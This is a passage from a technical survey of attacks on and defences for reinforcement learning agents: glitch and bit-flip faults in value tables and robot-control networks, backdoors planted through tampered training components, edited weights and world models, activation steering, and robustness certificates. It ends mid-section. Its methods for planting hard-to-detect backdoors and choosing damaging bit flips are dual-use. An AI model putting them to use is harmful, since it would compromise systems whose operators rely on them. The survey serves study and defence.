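Slooff and colleagues also attacked a tabular agent that controlled the lights at a simulated four-way junction. Its table had 256 states, describing the lane queues, and two actions, one for each signal phase. The agent started with a good policy and kept learning with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The researchers disturbed its updates until one of the 512 entries became +∞, then stopped and let the agent run for 100 episodes.

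The vehicles' accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, roughly 148 times as long, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35, although only about 20 table entries (4%) became infinite. Neither measure recovered, and three repeats gave consistent results.

The infinity spread through the maximum in the update. Suppose one entry for state B is +∞, so the highest value in B is +∞ too. When the controller next moves from state A to B, the new value of that move is

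0.9 × (old value) + 0.1 × (r + 0.99 × ∞) = ∞

and any state that leads to A can be next. A finite error weakens as it spreads, but an infinite one doesn't. An infinite value also beats every finite one, so the controller keeps choosing moves that lead back to the damaged states. About 13 entries were infinite within 200 updates.

The spread probably stopped at 20 entries because the gridlocked controller kept returning to the same few states. The other 492 entries were still finite, but the controller hardly used them. The harm depends on how often the agent visits the damaged rows, so the share of damaged entries is a poor measure of it.

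The collapse also depended on the number format. A table of 8-bit integers can't store an infinity, and a program that uses floating-point numbers could check for infinite or NaN values before storing them. Slooff and colleagues suggest such a check but did not test it. They note that a glitch could disrupt the check, and that the check would not catch a wrong finite value.

The design of some tabular algorithms makes damage less local. Robust Q-learning, which prepares an agent for uncertainty about the environment's dynamics, includes the lowest state value in the whole table in every update target. A state's value is the highest entry in its row, so it could become −∞ only if every entry in the row were −∞. Every later update would then use that value, even in distant states. Slooff and colleagues did not measure whether faults spread faster with this algorithm.

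### Three copies of a table

Triple modular redundancy, a classic protection against hardware faults, keeps three copies of the data and uses the majority value. In the version Slooff and colleagues tested, the agent chose actions by a vote among three tables. After each update, a second vote corrected the entry the agent had just written.

With this protection in place, the researchers tried 200 times to corrupt an update of the traffic controller. The glitch damaged the table in 72 attempts, and the vote repaired it every time. In the other 128, the device halted. An attacker can therefore still shut the controller down, although an operator would notice that sooner than a bad policy.

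The vote can't correct an error that reaches all three copies. The program reads each reward once and uses it for all of them, so if a glitch changes a reward from 0 to 2.123, all three copies end up with the same wrong value. The voting code also runs only once. On Frozen Lake, voltage glitches during the vote could still change the chosen action, though less consistently than without the protection. The tests used only one glitch per update, so they did not test what an attacker could do by hitting two copies in succession.

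Copying a small table takes little memory. The traffic controller's 512 entries take up about 2 kilobytes, so two extra copies need about 4 kilobytes. Two extra copies of a network with seven billion one-byte weights would need 14 gigabytes.

### Recovery from a wrong weight

Slooff and colleagues tested how damage spreads when states share weights. They inserted one wrong value at a time into linear agents and let each agent learn for up to 600 more episodes. The finite values ranged from −10³⁰ to 10³⁰. They counted an agent as recovered once it had an optimal policy again.

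| Features | Learning rate | Map | Faults that changed the policy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, one-hot | 0.7 | Standard | 23 of 91 | 23 of 23 |
| 8, shared | 0.001 | Different holes | 56 of 91 | 26 of 56 |
| 4, shared | 0.01 | No holes | 48 of 84 | 35 of 48 |

The one-hot agent, which stores the same numbers as a table, always recovered, taking a median of three episodes. This seems to support the belief that damage to a table stays local. However, the three agents also had different maps and learning rates, so Slooff and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to feature sharing alone.

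The learning rates could explain much of the gap. With one-hot features and a learning rate of 0.7, four updates reduce an error of 10 to below 0.1 if the target stays the same. The agent with eight features had a learning rate of 0.001 and feature values between 0 and 1, so one update removes at most 0.8% of the error at a state. At that rate, the same reduction takes at least 570 updates. The recovery rates also follow the order of the learning rates, not the number of features.

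The share of faults that changed the policy is better evidence for local damage, because it depends less on how fast the agent learns afterwards. A wrong value changed the policy in 25% of cases with one-hot features and in about 60% with shared features. This fits the idea that shared weights carry an error to more states, but the tests used different maps, so the comparison doesn't support a firm conclusion.

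Infinite and NaN values were much worse for all three agents. Of the 84 that changed a policy, only 10 were followed by recovery.

A one-hot agent and a table behave identically with ordinary numbers, but these faults can affect them differently. The one-hot agent computes an action's value by multiplying every weight by a feature and adding up the results. In floating-point arithmetic 0 × ∞ is NaN, so one infinite weight makes that action's value NaN in all the other states. A table lookup reads only the current state's row. In one example, the weight for moving right in cell 4 was +∞. The agent at first moved down into cell 4 as usual, and the infinity then spread to its weights for moving down. Further updates turned the values of both actions into NaN, and the agent could no longer reach the goal by acting greedily.

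A fault during training can affect an entire deep network, because a training step normally rewrites every weight, while a tabular update changes only one entry. Slooff and colleagues used glitches to disturb single training steps of a small deep Q-network at three stages of its training. Between 29% and 35% of the glitch settings changed the weights in at least one of three attempts. In the worst trial at each stage, all 340 weights became NaN. These counts do not show whether the deep agent is more vulnerable than the tabular and linear agents.

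### Random bit flips

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods more directly in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*. They trained a table and a neural network to cross the same small grid, stored both as 8-bit numbers, and flipped random bits in memory, repeating each test 1,000 times. They were studying accidental faults, such as those caused by stray particles.

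When the flips happened once during training, both agents' rewards collapsed, but the network recovered faster, within a few episodes. After faults in the 900th episode, the tabular agent needed about twice as many episodes as the network to get back above a 95% success rate.

Wan and colleagues attribute this to the network's more advanced training method. Shared weights may also have helped, because one update to a network can improve the values of many states, whereas a tabular agent has to revisit each entry damaged by flips to correct it.

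The network failed to learn when only 0.2% of its memory bits were permanently stuck at 1, but bits stuck at 0 made almost no difference up to 0.7%. Most of its weights were close to zero, and a small positive number has zeros in its highest bits. Forcing the bit worth 64 to 1 turns a stored 3 into 67, which is far larger than most of the network's other weights. The table's values were more spread out, and the two types of fault had similar effects on it.

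This difference suggests a simple defence for networks. Wan and colleagues recorded the normal range of weights in each layer and skipped any operation that used a value more than 10% outside it. This doubled the success rate on the grid under faults, increased a simulated drone's flight distance by 39%, and added less than 3% to the running time. The same check would probably catch fewer faults in a table, where large values are common.

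### Carefully chosen bits

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage than random flips would. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed this in *Bit-Flip Attack* for an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

The search for bits to flip uses the same linear approximation as the fast gradient sign method, but applies it to weights instead of pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, and flipping a bit changes that weight by Δw, the loss changes by about g × Δw. The attacker calculates this for every bit and picks those with the largest effect.

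Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the idea to large networks that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. These networks learn mainly from recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but they also make a long series of decisions. In one set of simulated tasks, three chosen flips reduced the success rate from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. In the set with the longest tasks, a single chosen flip was enough. The three flips changed each movement only modestly, but the errors built up over about 200 steps.

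Networks that output an action directly failed after one to five flips, while those that start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps took roughly 100 to 300 flips to fail.

Gao and colleagues also loaded the equivalent of 100 bit flips into the network of a real robot arm. The arm then failed all 20 attempts to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded 14 times with the unaltered network and 16 times with 100 random flips. The researchers made the changes in software, not by physically flipping bits in memory. Earlier researchers have flipped about eight bits in graphics memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, so an attack with one to five flips may be feasible, but one with hundreds remains unproven.

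The most damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers. Protecting the 3.1% of weights in one early layer of a directly controlled robot kept its success rate at 60% under 100 bit flips, even when the attacker searched again among the remaining weights. Protecting only the output layer had almost no effect, because the attacker could flip bits in the early layer instead.

An attacker who can read a value table can find its most sensitive number without a gradient. In Frozen Lake, the agent starts in a corner, and if the attacker makes "left" the highest-valued action there, a greedy agent walks into the wall until the episode ends. Changing one of the table's 64 numbers reduces the agent's success rate to zero, although the other 15 rows are correct. An agent that is still learning would eventually correct a finite error like this, but one with a frozen table would not. If a large table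 has no state that every episode must pass through, the attacker would have to change many rows to cause failures.

### Backdoors without access to training

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without taking part in the victim's training. One of their attacks, TrojanentRL, hides in a software component that stores recent experience for training. A developer who downloads and uses the component unknowingly trains a backdoored agent, even if they design a new network and train it from scratch.

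Their other attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained network and needs no training data. It changes one neuron in each layer to form a chain that stays inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the output towards the action the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the network behaves as if those neurons were missing. Large networks can often lose a few neurons without playing much worse, so the attack is hard to notice.

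The table shows the share of the normal score each agent kept without the trigger, then how often it took the attacker's action with the trigger.

| Game | Tampered component | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 97% | 100% / 99% |
| Breakout | 98% / 30% | 100% / 100% |
| Qbert | 90% / 31% | 85% / 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% / 23% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% / 97% | 87% / 100% |
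| Beam Rider | 91% / 100% | 94% / 100% |

The trigger did serious harm even where the tampered component rarely produced the chosen action, reducing the return in Space Invaders by 78%. With edited weights, the trigger reduced returns by 73% to 100%, depending on the game.

Two defences that worked against TrojDRL failed against the edited weights. With the trigger present, SHINE restored a TrojDRL agent's score in Breakout to 330, but the agent with edited weights scored only 5. An older defence, BIRD, raised the scores to 275 and 17 respectively. Vyas and colleagues argue that defences should examine the activity of neurons instead of looking for triggers in the observations.

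An attacker can edit a finished table just as easily, but has to alter each triggered row separately because the table has no spare neurons in which to hide a chain. A tampered component, however, could poison a tabular agent's rewards just as it does a network's.

### Changing activations

Few studies deliberately change the activations of a reinforcement learning agent, and most of those aim to understand or steer the agent, not to attack it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that was trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. After training, the agent sometimes went there even when the cheese was elsewhere.

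A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids whose activations were high at the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these grids with those from another maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the preferred move changed in 11% of cases.

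Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of the grids to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the corresponding part of the maze. But some places were hard to send the agent to, and changing all 11 grids worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than either, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

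Changing a single activation can redirect a deep reinforcement learning agent from many positions at once. To send a tabular agent to a new destination, an attacker would have to change the preferred action in every cell where the new route differs from the old one. However, the network returns to normal as soon as the attacker stops changing the activation, while a table that is no longer being trained keeps its altered entries.

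*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a similar intervention on a simpler agent. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adds fixed offsets to the activations in two hidden layers of a gridworld agent, to make it prefer one of two routes to the goal.

Accidental faults give some idea of how harmful errors in activations are compared with errors in weights. On the simulated drone, Wan and colleagues found that temporary faults in activations shortened flights more than faults in the camera image, but less than faults in the weights. The network reuses each weight in its image-processing layers across the whole image, so one wrong weight affects many results. Permanent faults in the memory that held the activations were disastrous because they affected every decision.

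### Opponents that read activations

Casper and colleagues studied attackers that can see a victim's activations in a simulated football game, where each agent controls a team of 11. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained opponents against them. Some opponents saw only the game, while others also saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, the activations of its last hidden layer, or all of these.

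Every kind of inside information about the victim helped the attackers. Those that could see its activations did as well after 5 million steps as those without access did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. Seeing only the action probabilities and the value estimate gave a smaller but still clear advantage. The attackers receive this information before choosing their own move, so they have some indication of what the victim is about to do.

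An attacker that can read a table gets the victim's value estimates and, if the victim acts greedily, its exact next action. A table has no activations that could reveal more. But on a small problem, an attacker that has the whole table and knows the rules of the game can calculate the best reply in every state instead of learning from experience.

Attackers will often lack such access, but developers have it for their own agents, so Casper and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to find weaknesses before release. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to change activations in GPT-2, a small language model, so that the model produced offensive text. The attacker did better when it could see the activations it was changing.

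### Memory and world models

Agents normally discard their activations after each decision, but some carry them forward as memory. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, keeps a compressed description of the situation, called the latent state, and updates it at every step. It also learns a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change after each action, and trains its policy on these predictions. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, points out that a false image can affect the agent's memory, value estimates and predictions of the future as well as its current action.

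Nearly all published attacks on latent states still work by altering the agent's observations. In *WMAttack* (2026), for example, the attacker may alter images but not the policy or the world model. *TRAP* (2026) describes the security of agents with world models as relatively underexplored. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that an attack designed to disturb the latent state doesn't prove that the disturbed state caused the failure, since the same image can affect other parts of the agent.

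The few experiments that change these internal parts directly give mixed results. According to Wang and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a network that predicted the motion of CartPole. The agent then controlled the pole much worse, although the network predicted recorded data as well as before. In another experiment in the survey, corrupting a robot's predictions of the future had little effect on its performance, perhaps because its actions hardly depended on them. Memory can also prolong an attack. In tests of a backdoor called TrojanWorld, the agent's behavior after the trigger disappeared depended on whether it carried its state forward indefinitely or used only a short window of observations.

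In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a world model that other developers would download and build on. The victim trains its own policy on clean data with its own rewards. When the trigger appears in an image, the world model moves the latent state to a region the attacker has prepared. In that region, the attacker's chosen action seems to keep the situation stable, while every other action seems to lead somewhere bad. The victim's policy has learned to choose actions that look safe, so it takes the attacker's chosen action.

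In the strongest settings, the attack controlled the agent on every step where the trigger was present. The attack stopped when the trigger disappeared, and agents kept at least about 75% of their normal success rate without the trigger. Moderate retraining on clean data did not remove the triggered failure, and retraining aggressive enough to remove it also seriously damaged normal performance.

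A tabular agent can also have a world model, stored as a table of transition probabilities, and corrupting one entry may distort the values of many states. Suppose a false entry makes a dead end appear to lead to the goal. An agent that recalculates its plan from the table will immediately overvalue every state from which it can reach the dead end. Ordinary Q-learning would spread the same error back only one step at a time, as the agent revisited those states.

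### The program around a table

A value table has no activations, but an attacker can alter the table row number that the agent's program computes from sensor readings. In the 4×4 version of Frozen Lake, this number is the cell number, which fits into four bits. Flipping the highest bit turns cell 0 into cell 8, two rows further down the grid. The agent then uses the wrong table row, as it would after a false observation, even though its sensors worked correctly. If a neural network converts camera images into table row numbers, an attacker can target that network's weights and activations.

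A fault in the encoding program can also cause much wider damage than a fault in one table entry. Suppose the program divides the readings from each of four sensors into ten bins, which gives a table of 10,000 rows. If an attacker changes the stored boundary between two neighbouring bins of one sensor, the agent can confuse any of 1,000 pairs of rows, one for each combination of the other three sensors' bins. Every table entry would still be correct, so inspecting the table alone would not reveal the fault.

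## Exhaustive checks for tables and certificates for networks

A value table shows which action a greedy agent will take in every state, but not how often those actions will end in failure. Anyone who also knows the environment's transition probabilities can calculate the exact failure rate, both when the agent is under attack and when it isn't. A network that takes images or continuous readings as input has too many possible states to list. The usual substitute is a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change an action or push the return below a stated level.

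### An exact check with three states

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a corridor, then a landing beside a staircase, then a ramp up to its goal. It can move fast or slowly.

| Place | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Reaches the landing | Reaches the landing |
| Landing | Reaches the ramp 80%, falls 20% | Reaches the ramp 98%, falls 2% |
| Ramp | Reaches the goal 90%, rolls back to the landing 10% | Reaches the goal 50%, rolls back to the landing 50% |

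The robot's table selects "fast" in the corridor, "slow" on the landing and "fast" on the ramp. With one action per state, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Write f for the probability that the robot eventually falls:

- f(corridor) = f(landing)
- f(landing) = 0.02 + 0.98 f(ramp)
- f(ramp) = 0.1 f(landing)

Solving these gives f(landing) = 0.02/0.902, so the robot falls on 2.2% of deliveries. This figure includes deliveries on which it rolls back many times. A larger table gives one linear equation per state, and programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can set up and solve the equations.

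### The worst false reports

Now suppose an attacker sees where the robot is and can report either the true place or a neighbouring one. On the landing, reporting the corridor or the ramp makes the robot move fast. On the ramp, reporting the landing makes it move slowly. The worst attack satisfies a Bellman equation in which the attacker maximises the failure probability:

- f(landing) = max(0.02 + 0.98 f(ramp), 0.2 + 0.8 f(ramp))
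- f(ramp) = max(0.1 f(landing), 0.5 f(landing))

The solution is 1/3 on the landing and 1/6 on the ramp. The attacker therefore raises the failure rate from 2.2% to 33.3%, and no other strategy using these reports can raise it further. An attacker who lied only on the landing would raise the rate to 21.7%. Lying on the ramp does no immediate harm, but it often sends the robot back to the landing, where it may fall. This problem is a state-adversarial Markov decision process small enough to solve by hand.

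The same calculation can compare policies. A robot that moves slowly everywhere falls during 3.9% of deliveries, with or without an attacker, because false reports don't affect it. It is the safer choice if an attacker is present on more than about 5.5% of deliveries.

An agent with a belief set is harder to check than a greedy one, because the state must include the set of places the agent considers possible. On the 25-cell grid that Venkatesh and colleagues used, there are about 34 million such sets.

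### Wrong models and too many states

An exact calculation is only as accurate as the model of the environment it uses. Suppose the designer based the robot's 2% risk of falling on two falls in 100 trials. The true risk could plausibly be as high as 7%, in which case the robot would fall on 7.7% of deliveries even without an attacker.

An error in the written model can be worse. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes a machine with ten levels of wear (0 to 9). An early repair costs 2, and a repair at level 9 costs 5. But the printed formula for wear gives no probability of moving from a lower level to level 9, presumably because of a misprint. A model checker given this formula would prove that a machine starting at a lower level never needs a repair.

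The number of states is the other obstacle. Dividing the readings from each of six sensors into 100 bins gives a trillion states. If each reading can stay in its bin or move to either neighbouring bin, every state has up to 729 successors. A single pass over all the states and their successors would take more than eight days at a billion operations per second, and the calculation usually needs many passes.

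Binning also makes the check inexact. A pole leaning at 0.1° and one leaning at 3.9° can share a bin but move to different bins next, so no single transition probability is right for the whole bin. A checker can use the lowest and highest possible probabilities instead, but this gives only bounds on the failure rate, which may be wide.

On a small set of states, however, a network is as easy to check as a table. A tester can run a Frozen Lake network once in each of the 16 cells, record the chosen actions and analyse the resulting Markov chain. Exact checking therefore depends on whether the states can be listed, not on how the agent stores its values.

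### Why networks are hard to verify

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If an attacker can vary the observation, some units may be on for some permitted observations and off for others. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and its range of outputs is easy to calculate. But if k units can switch, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

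Finding the exact range is NP-complete, according to *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020). No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size. Exact methods can still work on small networks, or where few units are undecided.

Interval bounds are much cheaper. They pass the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose

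Q = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

where x lies between 1 and 3. The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts Q between −1 and 3. In fact Q is exactly 1 throughout this range. The bounds are valid but loose, because they ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

Everett and colleagues' method, CARRL, keeps track of some of this dependence by using linear functions as bounds. If an undecided unit's input z lies between l and u, its output lies between two parallel lines:

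uz/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l)

For l = −1 and u = 3, the lower and upper bounds are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. The gap between them passes into the next layer, so the bounds tend to loosen as the network gets deeper.

If one action's lowest possible Q-value is above the highest possible value of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the greedy choice. This certifies one action at one state. When no action can be certified, CARRL takes the one with the highest guaranteed lower bound. This is the worst-case rule from the grid experiment, but it uses a bound instead of table lookups.

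In an earlier version of the work, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), noise reduced a CartPole agent's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. These scores were measured, and CARRL does not guarantee them. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL's guarantee applies to the network's estimate of an action's value. If the estimate is wrong, a bound on it does not limit the loss of actual reward.

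### From one action to a whole episode

Certifying most of an agent's actions may guarantee little about its return. If each action has a 99% chance of being certified, independently of the others, the chance that all 500 actions in an episode are certified is only 0.7%. Each uncertified action could leave the agent in more than one state, so the number of possible routes can double each time.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both single actions and whole episodes. For single actions, they average the Q-values over random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to the observation. With the averaged values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, let q₁ be the highest and q₂ the second highest. The action can't change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is less than

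r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.13σ. More noise makes the averaged values change more gradually, but it also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so increasing σ does not always help.

For whole episodes, a search follows every action an attacker could cause the agent to take and records the lowest return. The search requires a deterministic environment and covers only one starting state. Its running time can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps ahead in Pong and Freeway but only 10 in CartPole and a driving task. RadialRL, which trains against the worst-case loss, had the best bounds in Freeway. For some agents, the guaranteed return equalled the return measured under attack over a wide range of budgets. In Pong, the bounds were above zero only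 for small perturbations.

The search estimates each averaged Q-value from samples, so every certified action has a 5% chance of error. If an episode depends on 20 certified actions, confidence that all 20 certificates hold falls to 36%. Wu and colleagues expect the number of attackable states to be small in practice.

They also derived a cheaper bound from complete noisy episodes. If the attacker can make a change of length ε at each of H steps, the median return under attack is at least as high as a low percentile of the returns without an attack, namely

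Φ(−ε√H/σ)

Ten thousand episodes are too few to estimate percentiles below about 0.03%. For H = 500, this limits ε to about 0.15σ. Most Pong agents could tolerate a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03, so the largest certifiable ε is below 0.005 for the whole frame, little more than one brightness step on a single pixel. This bound also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the noise during the episode.

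### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues removed that assumption with policy smoothing, in which the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation in training and in use. An attack shifts the centre of this noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the agent mostly receives observations that could also have occurred without an attack.

An adaptive attacker complicates the argument, because the agent's actions can reveal how the noise fell on earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case is nevertheless simple: it is as if the attacker spent the whole budget on one number in the first observation. If the agent reaches a given return with probability p without an attack, it does so under attack with a probability of at least

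Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the Euclidean length of all the changes in the episode combined. For p = 95%, the guaranteed probability is 87% when B is half of σ, 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice σ.

The proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it would also cover a large table of binned readings. The tester needs only a way to play many episodes, not a list of states or a model of the transitions. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per agent. At the speed they report, that many full games of Pong would take 11 to 13 hours.

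Smoothing gave useful guarantees in CartPole and in a one-goal version of Pong that typically lasts about 100 steps. In both, the smoothed agent's guaranteed mean return was higher than an unprotected agent's measured return under attack. The method failed on a full game of Pong, where a player needs 21 goals to win. The budget needed to attack every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a B of 0.5σ in one round becomes 2.3σ over 21 rounds, but the agent can't tolerate any more noise.

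A Euclidean budget can also cover smaller changes than it seems to. Changing all 7,056 pixels in each of 100 frames by 0.001, the amount that often halved Atari scores in Huang and colleagues' early tests, gives a total Euclidean length of 0.84. To guarantee even the 74% in the example above, σ would have to be 0.84 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact, so any stronger guarantee has to use some knowledge of the task.

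### Later certificates

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a lower bound on the mean return directly by optimisation. Li and colleagues extended this approach in 2026 to an objective that penalises risk:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

where X is the return, E is the average over episodes and β is negative. If the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its mean is 5, but with β = −0.2 its risk-adjusted value is only 2.8.

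Training with a moderately negative β generally gave higher guaranteed returns than training for the mean, even when the certificate was for the mean. In the machine task, Li and colleagues explain that a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the guarantees because the policy made unnecessary repairs, which reduced its return.

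They tested perturbations of up to 1 in Lunar Lander with noise of only 0.05. At a perturbation of 0.2, the noisy readings with and without an attack overlap by less than 5%, so the method can guarantee little beyond that. The other tasks were CartPole and the ten-level machine. None used images, so the long Atari games on which policy smoothing failed remain a challenge.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies a statistical test to complete policies. In one navigation task, a PPO agent reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but broke its safety limit in 10.6% of them. Given sampling error, the true failure rate could be as high as 11.3%, so the agent failed the test, which allows at most 5%. Small perturbations hardly changed the rate. The test works equally well for tables and networks, but it bounds the failure rate only under the perturbations it samples. Even 10,000 episodes without a failure would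 show only that the rate was probably below 0.03%.

### Certificates against poisoned data

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies agents that learn from a fixed set of records. The attacker can add, delete or alter a limited number of them. The defence uses differential privacy, a technique originally designed to keep published results from revealing any one person's data. Noise is added to each training update so that no small group of records has much influence on the outcome.

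Suppose that changing the permitted number of records can raise the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^κ, plus a small amount δ. If returns lie between 0 and b, and clean data give an expected return of J, poisoned data give at least

e^(−κ) (J − bδ)

For J = 80, b = 100, δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.69, the guaranteed return is about 40. Allowing the attacker to change more records increases κ and lowers the guarantee.

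In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their method guaranteed that the loss would be no more than 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned. The previous method, COPA, could guarantee this for only 0.008%. Unlike COPA, the new method doesn't require a deterministic environment or a finite set of actions.

The guarantee holds on average over the random noise in training, so an individual agent can do worse. The starting point J is also for an agent trained with this noise, and such an agent may already perform worse than an ordinary one.

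This formula does not require a neural network, so a tabular learner could use the same defence. Even without added noise, tabular Q-learning already has a certificate that the errors in its values are at most Δ/(1 − γ). But that certificate assumes a limit on the size of every false reward, while Liu and colleagues limit how many records the attacker can change and allow any change to those records.

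### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical inspection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

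One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The altered classifier changes its output when the input contains a valid signature. If signatures are impossible to forge in practice, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This guarantee covers only inspectors who can query the classifier but can't read its code or weights.

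Another construction goes undetected by an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws some of a model's weights at random and learns the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these weights from properly drawn ones would require efficiently solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Cryptographers believe no efficient solution exists, because one would also solve certain hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, under a different assumption.

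These proofs concern classifiers trained on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning agents. A greedy policy with two actions also sorts observations into two classes, so the signature construction should apply to it. The stronger result doesn't automatically extend to a deep Q-network, whose training adjusts the weights in every layer.

The result also limits robustness certificates. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce classifiers that look the same but can be fooled near every input. No efficient procedure could reliably certify the robust classifiers and reject the backdoored ones, because doing so would detect the backdoor. Smoothing can avoid this problem because it adds noise to the inputs instead of evaluating the original classifier. However, an attacker who knows how much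 noise will be added can design a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input.

A value table can't hide a signature check in its rows, because responding to a 128-bit signature would take a row for each possible value, or about 3 × 10³⁸ rows. The program that converts sensor readings into row numbers could still contain such a check.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If a network can learn the rule for recognising triggers through a training procedure, a defender who has that procedure, the network's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too.

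Kaneko tested this on four language models. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. The result is compatible with Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, because the attacker in those proofs controls the random numbers or the weights. Reconstructing the rule also requires known examples of triggers, which a defender may not have, and the result does not provide a way to detect an unknown backdoor.

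### Decision trees and testing tools

A decision tree is easier to check than most networks and can be far smaller than a table. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual readings, such as whether a pole's angle is above 1.5°, so each path through the tree covers a box-shaped region of readings and ends in an action. If an attacker can shift every reading by up to ε, the possible false observations also form a box, and the attacker can cause only the actions whose regions overlap it. For a tree with 50 final branches, proving whether an attack can change the action takes at most 50 comparisons. A table for six sensors with 100 bins each would need a trillion rows, but a tree may need only a few dozen branches.

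This proof covers one decision. To calculate the failure rate over an episode, a checker still needs a model of the environment, and states in the same region may lead to different next states.

Developers can obtain a tree by distillation, which means training a network and then fitting a tree to imitate its actions. The tree may act differently from the network, so a proof about the tree applies only if the developer uses the tree rather than the network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, avoids the information loss from distillation by training the tree policy directly. The tree makes hard yes-or-no choices when it acts, and the training algorithm uses a smooth approximation of these choices to calculate gradients.

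Where proofs are impractical, developers can still search for failures. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for this. The tool wraps the simulator's functions for starting an episode and taking a step, so a tester can change the conditions without rewriting the simulator. The paper's running example is an agent landing a spacecraft. Search-based testing looks for starting conditions that lead to a crash, such as a high altitude with little fuel. Adversarial testing supplies false altitude readings. Metamorphic testing compares related runs when nobody knows the correct actions, for example by checking that the agent uses more thrust when gravity increases, as it should.

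These methods work on tables, trees and networks, but passing the tests does not prove that a policy is safe. A tester who tried false reports only on the landing would measure the delivery robot's failure rate as about 22% and miss the attack that raises it to 33%.

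## Auditing a learned value function

An auditor who suspects tampering needs to know whether the agent's value estimates are right and which features of a situation they depend on. A proof that the policy behaves safely within stated limits does not show either of these.

### From residuals to errors

The Bellman residual of an entry is its stored value minus the value it should equal, given the rest of the table:

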